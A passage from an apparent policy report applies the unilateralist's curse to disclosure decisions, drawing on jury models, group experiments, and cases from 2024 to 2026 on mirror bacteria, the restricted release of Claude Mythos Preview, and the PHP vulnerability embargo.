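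To interpret her colleagues' silence, a real scientist also has to know how they decide. If the other 14 are naive actors, their silence makes the odds 1.6 million to 1 against publication. If they never publish anything controversial, the odds are still 3 to 1 in favour. She would observe the same silence in both cases. An agreed procedure is useful partly because it removes this guesswork.

### Veto-holders who allow for one another

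The post takes its reasoning from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which is about juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if everyone else votes guilty, and in that case the others presumably have evidence of guilt. A juror who privately leans towards innocence therefore has some reason to vote guilty. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

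A consensus rule for disclosure has the same structure, with publication taking the place of conviction. If 15 scientists with 75% accurate impressions each object whenever they have doubts, they will almost never publish a harmful discovery, but they will suppress a good one 98.7% of the time. A rational veto-holder, however, considers what to do if all the others have approved. If publishing a harmful discovery is as bad as suppressing a good one, she objects only about 15% of the time when she has doubts. The group then publishes a harmful discovery 17.7% of the time, ten times as often as under majority rule, and still suppresses 42.6% of good discoveries.

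This weakens the case for vetoes, because much of the protection they seem to offer depends on people objecting without thinking about what everyone else's approval means. Enlarging the panel doesn't restore the protection in this example, where a panel of three rational veto-holders publishes a harmful discovery 10.8% of the time and a very large panel publishes it 19.2% of the time.

Veto-holders do object more often when wrongful publication is much worse than wrongful silence. If it is 18 times as bad, each objects on about 44% of the occasions when she has doubts. The group then publishes only 0.2% of harmful discoveries, but it suppresses 83% of good ones. Even with harm weighted this heavily, requiring nine approvals out of 15 would be much better, because it would let through 0.4% of harmful discoveries and suppress only 5.7% of good ones.

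In this model of a jury, one vote to acquit ends the case, and jurors don't talk to each other first. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) defends unanimity by adding mistrials and communication among jurors to the model. Both additions matter for disclosure. If an objection sends a discovery to a second panel instead of keeping it secret for good, an objector risks less, so she has less reason to ignore her own doubts.

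Communication makes a bigger difference. If the 15 scientists have the same goal and weigh the two mistakes equally, each can honestly state her impression, and they can all follow the balance of the evidence. They will then be wrong 1.7% of the time under any rule, even one that lets any of them publish alone. The choice between a majority and a veto matters much more when people weigh the harms differently or can't talk freely. For example, someone who greatly fears publication might overstate her evidence against it. It is also unclear whether a veto makes people talk more. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

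### Policymakers, doctors and a game with two boxes

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about real people. Joshua Lewis of New York University is not the Lewis who applied the curse to horsepox in 2018, though the paper also opens with that example. The team ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplemental studies with another 847. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, while others were economic games with members of the public. In every case, everyone able to "impose" an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

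Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often impose an event when their own information makes it look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. This makes them act too often, as the curse predicts. But people also dislike being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes decline to impose an event that seems desirable. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people impose too much overall. The aversion to responsibility reduces the excess when only a few people can impose the event and they know the stakes are high.

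The fifth experiment was a game with two boxes, A and B, one of which held a prize. Baldava describes the rules in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the game built in July 2025 for a course at the Santa Fe Institute. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses to impose, in which case it must open box B. Each member privately receives a clue that points to one of the boxes and has a stated chance, from 51% to 100%, of being right. Each member then decides how strong a clue pointing to B must be before she imposes.

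A naive actor would impose on any clue above 50%. The people in the experiment were more careful than that. In the simulation, whose settings Baldava fitted to the experiment's data, the average person in a group of three imposes only at about 76% confidence. The equilibrium threshold for three people is about 75%. But the equilibrium rises steeply as the group grows, while people's actual threshold barely moves. These thresholds imply the following chances that a group opens B when the prize is in A:

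| Group size | People's average threshold | Equilibrium threshold | Wrongly opens B at people's average | Wrongly opens B at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% | 17% | 18% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% | 46% | 10% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% | 94% | 6% |

The close match for groups of three may well be luck rather than good reasoning, because a person who uses nearly the same threshold in every group will be about right for some size of group. Someone who had thought about the decisive case would have raised her threshold by much more than the observed one percentage point on learning that 49 others could impose. The business students who bid for jars of pennies in the 1980s made much the same mistake when they ignored the number of rival bidders.

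The averages also understate the problem, because people differ in caution as well as in knowledge. In Baldava's simulation, individual thresholds have a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points. In a group of ten, this spread raises the chance of wrongly opening B from 46% to about 54%, because the least cautious members are the most likely to impose that choice on the group.

In Baldava's settings, raising the prize from one cent to a dollar makes people about four percentage points more cautious, although higher stakes shouldn't change the threshold because the prize is worth the same in either box. In a group of three, the dollar prize pushes the average threshold to about 80%, above the equilibrium. Such a group misses a prize in B 26% of the time, compared with 16% at the equilibrium threshold, but wrongly opens B only 11% of the time instead of 18%. Its overall accuracy falls by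 only about one percentage point. Ignoring the size of a large group does much more harm in this game than being a little too cautious in a small one.

All these figures depend on how well Baldava's simple formulas fit the data, and the simulation involved no new participants. No one appears to have independently replicated the experiments, which matters because the difference between small and large groups is their most useful result for policy. If that difference holds up, a laboratory where three people know a secret may need little more than a reminder of what is at stake, while a field where fifty people could release it needs a rule or fewer people with access. According to Baldava, limiting the number of people who can impose is one of the main remedies that Lewis and colleagues suggest. Conjecture reached the same remedy through its calculations about leaks.

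### Juries in the laboratory and companies at auction

Other experiments reflect somewhat better on people's reasoning. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) gave groups of three or six people a jury-like decision. They varied whether conviction required a majority or unanimity, and whether the group could deliberate before voting. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence. This is roughly what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, and hard to explain if people simply follow their own evidence.

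The theory predicted the groups' decisions less well. One likely reason is that a unanimity rule magnifies small differences in individual behaviour. Suppose six jurors each have evidence that is 75% accurate, and regard wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal as equally bad. In equilibrium, a juror whose evidence points to innocence votes guilty 64% of the time, and the jury convicts an innocent defendant 15% of the time. If jurors with that evidence vote guilty only 50% of the time, the jury convicts an innocent defendant 6% of the time. Individuals can therefore behave roughly as the theory predicts while their group convicts innocent defendants less than half as often as predicted.

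The results of Guarnaschelli and colleagues are compatible with those of the box game, because their groups were small and the box game's players did badly only in large groups. They also suggest that people with a veto will sometimes fail to use it. If biosecurity reviewers behave like these participants, some who privately think a paper is dangerous will approve it because everyone else has to agree too. An organisation that relies on vetoes could reduce this risk by having reviewers record their assessments separately from their votes.

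Auctions offer evidence from outside the laboratory. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* reports that Hendricks and colleagues (2003) studied the winner's curse in US federal auctions of offshore oil and gas leases, where the curse was first noticed, and found that firms behaved impressively rationally. Companies, or at least those that stay in business, can evidently learn to allow for the curse.

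But an oil company has advantages over a scientist with a dangerous discovery. It bids on many tracts, finds out how much oil each one holds, pays for its own mistakes and can hire people to correct them. The scientist may have to decide whether to publish such a discovery only once in her career. If she publishes and nothing terrible happens, she can't tell whether she judged well or was lucky, and if she stays silent, she may never find out what publication would have done. The firms' success shows that people can correct for this kind of error after plenty of practice with clear feedback, but disclosure decisions seldom provide either.

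### Real disclosures and excessive silence

The scenario studies measure what people expect to do when they know that everyone involved shares their goal. They are weaker evidence of what a virologist would do after two years of work on a result that could establish her reputation. She might be wrong about her colleagues' goals or not know how many others have made the discovery. She could also call someone before deciding, which the box game doesn't allow and which might correct much of the error it measures.

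The experiments leave out factors that would change behaviour in different directions. The desire for credit would probably make scientists act more readily than study participants, especially when a rival might publish first. Aversion to sole responsibility is likely to be stronger when people could die than when a group could lose a dollar, which would make scientists more cautious. The experiments also leave out the risk of losing one's job, so their evidence that people usually impose too often is more relevant to publishing a striking scientific result than to criticising an employer or a funder.

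Lewis and colleagues come closest to measuring excessive silence when they observe people declining to impose something that seems desirable. An experimenter can tell when this is a mistake because she knows which box holds the prize. No study seems to have measured how often people wrongly withhold real discoveries, warnings or criticism, or whether this happens more often than wrongful release. Counting only what people published would miss these cases. A researcher would need cases in which a group considered a disclosure, withheld or delayed it, and recorded its reasons so that others could later compare them with what happened.

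## How groups decided what to disclose: three cases from 2024 to 2026

Three recent decisions are partial examples of such cases. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites, tried to keep two serious flaws secret until a fix was ready. In each case people withheld something for a time and later gave some explanation.

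Three cases can show how a procedure works or fails, but not how often groups disclose too much or too little. The sample is also skewed, because all three cases ended in publicity, while a group that wrongly buried a discovery would leave no account to study. The published accounts don't discuss the unilateralist's curse, so the comparison with the model is this report's interpretation.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

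Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Mirror bacteria would be synthetic organisms built from the opposite forms. Two of the scientists write in Think Global Health that these organisms could resist many of the body's immune defences and that someone could build them within 10 to 30 years. Some members of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

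Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist in the group, used to assume that the immune system would somehow detect any invader. She was greatly surprised when other scientists told her that mirror cells would probably be invisible to it. Informal conversations like these grew during 2023 and 2024 into a working group of 38 people. According to a press release from the research institute JCVI, they worked in nine countries and included experts in immunology, plant disease, ecology and biosecurity.

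The mix of fields mattered. If everyone trying to build mirror cells shared Adamala's assumption, a vote among them would have approved the work, however many took part. Most immunologists could not have built a mirror cell, so a vote limited to those able to build one would have excluded the people best placed to correct the mistake.

Any member of the group could have published the argument alone. An outsider who put the same facts together could have published it too, since scientists had never hidden their interest in making mirror life. Apparently nobody did so before the group was ready. Its members had time to talk for many months because the technology was at least a decade away.

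It is unclear what rule the group used to decide on publication. All 38 signed the article in Science, but that doesn't show whether each had a veto, because anyone who objected could have left without stopping the others. In the model, 38 people with independent errors would all approve a disclosure worth making (V* = +1) only about once in 700 attempts. Even for a much better disclosure (V* = +2), they would all agree only 42% of the time. The signatures therefore probably reflect long discussion, or the absence of people who disagreed, more than 38 separate judgements.

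In their 300-page technical report, the scientists acknowledged that publishing would draw attention to something destructive, and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat. They still favored publishing in this case, arguing that without a warning, well-meaning researchers would probably create mirror bacteria eventually. They also argued that people needed to start discussing safeguards while the technical obstacles were still formidable, because scientific progress would gradually remove them.

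The first reason holds in the decisive case, where nobody else gives the warning. Laboratories would then continue towards mirror life without knowing the danger, and only one would need to succeed. Building mirror bacteria is itself a unilateralist situation, and a public warning can correct many people's estimates of the danger at once. The second reason, which concerns malicious people as well as careless ones, is harder to assess. The warning may have given someone an idea that will become practical in 2045, and nobody will know for a long time whether the safeguards came first.

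Critics have mostly objected to the research restrictions that might follow from the warning. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, calls mirror organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others urge colleagues not to let speculation and anxiety guide decisions. They think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature, partly because the research could have medical benefits. A person could accept this argument and still think the scientists were right to publish the warning.

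Zhu's laboratory makes mirror-image peptides, short chains of the building blocks of proteins, so restrictions could affect him directly. The list of signatories doesn't make clear whether the group sought out researchers with his doubts before publishing. The group did ask for a broad conversation with policymakers and others afterwards. The public could then help decide what to do about mirror bacteria, but as with the airborne HIV, outsiders had no say in whether to disclose the information because asking them would have meant disclosing it.

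### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but released it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company thought the software industry needed time to prepare, as Willison (2026) explained that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

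Only Anthropic could release this model, but other companies could release models with similar abilities. By mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Anthropic's model at finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. As with GPT-2, withholding one company's model could not stop others from catching up, which this time took about five weeks.

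Outside testing confirmed that the model was more capable than earlier ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, at a time when AI models' cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly.

Some sceptics still thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI describes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence that Anthropic was too cautious, but it covers only a short period, and the organisations in Project Glasswing may already have fixed some of the flaws attackers would otherwise have used.

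Suppose that three developers, each with such a model, had agreed in advance on a rule for releasing them. With the errors assumed in the earlier examples, the rules would have performed as follows:

| Rule for three developers | Harmful release (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good release (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 40.4% | 99.6% |
| Two must agree | 6.8% | 93.2% |
| All must agree | 0.4% | 59.6% |

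Anthropic had already decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, so an agreement would not have changed that decision. It would mainly have affected OpenAI, which might have had to delay GPT-5.5. If the sceptics are right, a veto would have delayed a harmless product.

A strict consensus rule could also have made people less safe. Giving a model to selected organisations is a kind of release, so a rival with a veto could have blocked Project Glasswing and left defenders without the tool. Rivals gain from each other's delays, whereas everyone in the unilateralist's curse model wants the same thing. Outside testing would help, because a developer that objects for commercial reasons would have to explain why the results justify its objection.

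Limited access to Mythos Preview was a third option, which the simple model omits because it allows only releasing the model to everyone or withholding it. Limited access can raise the value of a later release by giving defenders time to repair their software. Developers could therefore agree to give defenders a fixed head start, after which each developer could decide alone whether to release, so nobody would have a permanent veto.

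Anthropic chose who received the model, and Axios describes companies and governments clamouring for access. In a later update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic said it had included organisations outside the United States and planned to offer similar abilities to many more for specific defensive tasks. It said it hoped to give defenders a permanent advantage.

### Deadlines instead of vetoes

PHP's maintainers were among those who benefited early, when an open-source security project helped them scan the language with Mythos. Reports from other companies later revealed the full danger of the worse of the two flaws. Those companies handled the secret through a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

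Under this practice, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who prepare a fix. Both sides then publish at an agreed time. The finder usually sets a deadline, often 90 days, and may publish when it passes even if the maintainers haven't finished the fix or have never replied. Maintainers can therefore delay publication but can't prevent it. Under a consensus rule, a maintainer who ignored the report could keep the flaw secret forever, leaving users exposed to anyone else who found it.

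The deadline can expose users before a fix exists, but it suits software because most flaws can be fixed within weeks or months, and publication is much safer after that. A pathogen has no comparable fix, so a 90-day limit would make little sense for the scientists with the airborne HIV.

PHP's security team once struggled to reach consensus, though over how to repair a flaw rather than whether to disclose it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer noticed the first signs of the worse flaw in 2024. There were several possible fixes, each with drawbacks. The security team, "operating on consensus", could not choose between them and feared getting it wrong, so work stalled and restarted over months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

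Requiring consensus was one cause among several. Nobody had yet shown how to exploit the flaw, and few developers understood that part of the language. The Foundation was also asking for donations when it blamed a lack of resources. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the security team runs separately from the Foundation, so the procedure the Foundation described was not entirely its own. Still, the Foundation's statement is a rare admission by people inside a project that requiring everyone's agreement helped leave a dangerous problem unsolved.

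On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP, reported a way for an outsider to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The fix came out 71 days later, within the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. The reports proved that the problem was dangerous and also raised the prospect of publication, so it is impossible to tell how much any deadline hurried the team.

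### The broken embargo

PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations turn into the versions that people install. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the team therefore had to tell these distributors about the vulnerabilities in advance, along with large hosting companies and firms that filter web traffic. Nils Adermann, a member of the PHP Foundation's board, said that close to 100 vendors were keeping the secret. If each had a 99% chance of waiting, there was only a 37% chance that all of them would.

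| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone makes the first recorded attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' official identifiers begin to spread online |
| 20 October | PHP announces a release for the next day, a day earlier than planned |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes versions with the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP publishes the fix for everyone |
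| 19 November | PHP repairs seven critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix |

Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, traces the leak to a post on Hacker News, a technology forum. The user who posted it later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user had wanted to alert others to an urgent update and had not known about any embargo. The user resembles the well-meaning individual in the model, but someone unaware that the vendors were keeping silent could not have taken their silence into account. A vote or veto among the vendors could not have bound this user, who was outside the group.

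Others then added to the leak, and each disclosure gave attackers new information. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its demonstration. The security company watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws while acknowledging that "we were all supposed to wait".

The partial leak also misled defenders. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes rumours that were right about the problem's severity but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated protective advice applied to only one of the two flaws, and people who knew this could not easily correct it while keeping the secret.

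In a public notice quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), PHP reserved the right to release the fix earlier if details became public or attackers began using the flaws. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, relied on a similar exception. By his account in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), his company used an AI model to find the problem in one night after a tip that something was coming. Other vendors then confirmed attacks. He discussed the matter with several researchers on a video call and decided to publish.

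Adermann replied that there had been no confirmed attacks, only people probing, and that Lorenc had acted "unilaterally" without contacting the PHP team. Lorenc said he had notified the group at once. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) and *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) both date the first attempts to four days before the release. This doesn't settle the dispute over the attacks, because those attempts may have failed.

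Lorenc's best argument was that if his company could find the flaw so easily, attackers could too, which made keeping it secret less useful. But his early release let attackers study the fix while most other users were still waiting for it. The benefit of releasing early was also small, because everyone else released the fix about six hours later.

The exception is reasonable, but it recreates the curse if each vendor can decide when it applies, because one vendor that wrongly concludes that attacks have begun can end the embargo for all. Letting only the PHP team decide would avoid this. That resembles the rule that the tallest person decides, but with a better-informed decision-maker, since the team knew more than most of the vendors.

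No great disaster followed. Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* on 30 October that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". Six weeks after the release, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The embargo may have prevented attacks by giving vendors time to prepare, but owners also took hundreds of websites offline. There is also no clear evidence that Chainguard's six hours did any harm. Arghire (2026) reported the incomplete fix in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* in November. It suggests that more time might have helped, though the team had already had ten weeks.

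The people with the least influence were those who run websites on old versions of PHP. Greig reports that the security company Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never receive a fix. The team helped others adapt the fix for some unsupported versions, but for owners who never install it, publication increased the danger without offering any protection. Those owners might have preferred permanent secrecy, but it probably would not have protected them for long, because Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz all reported the problem within two weeks in August.
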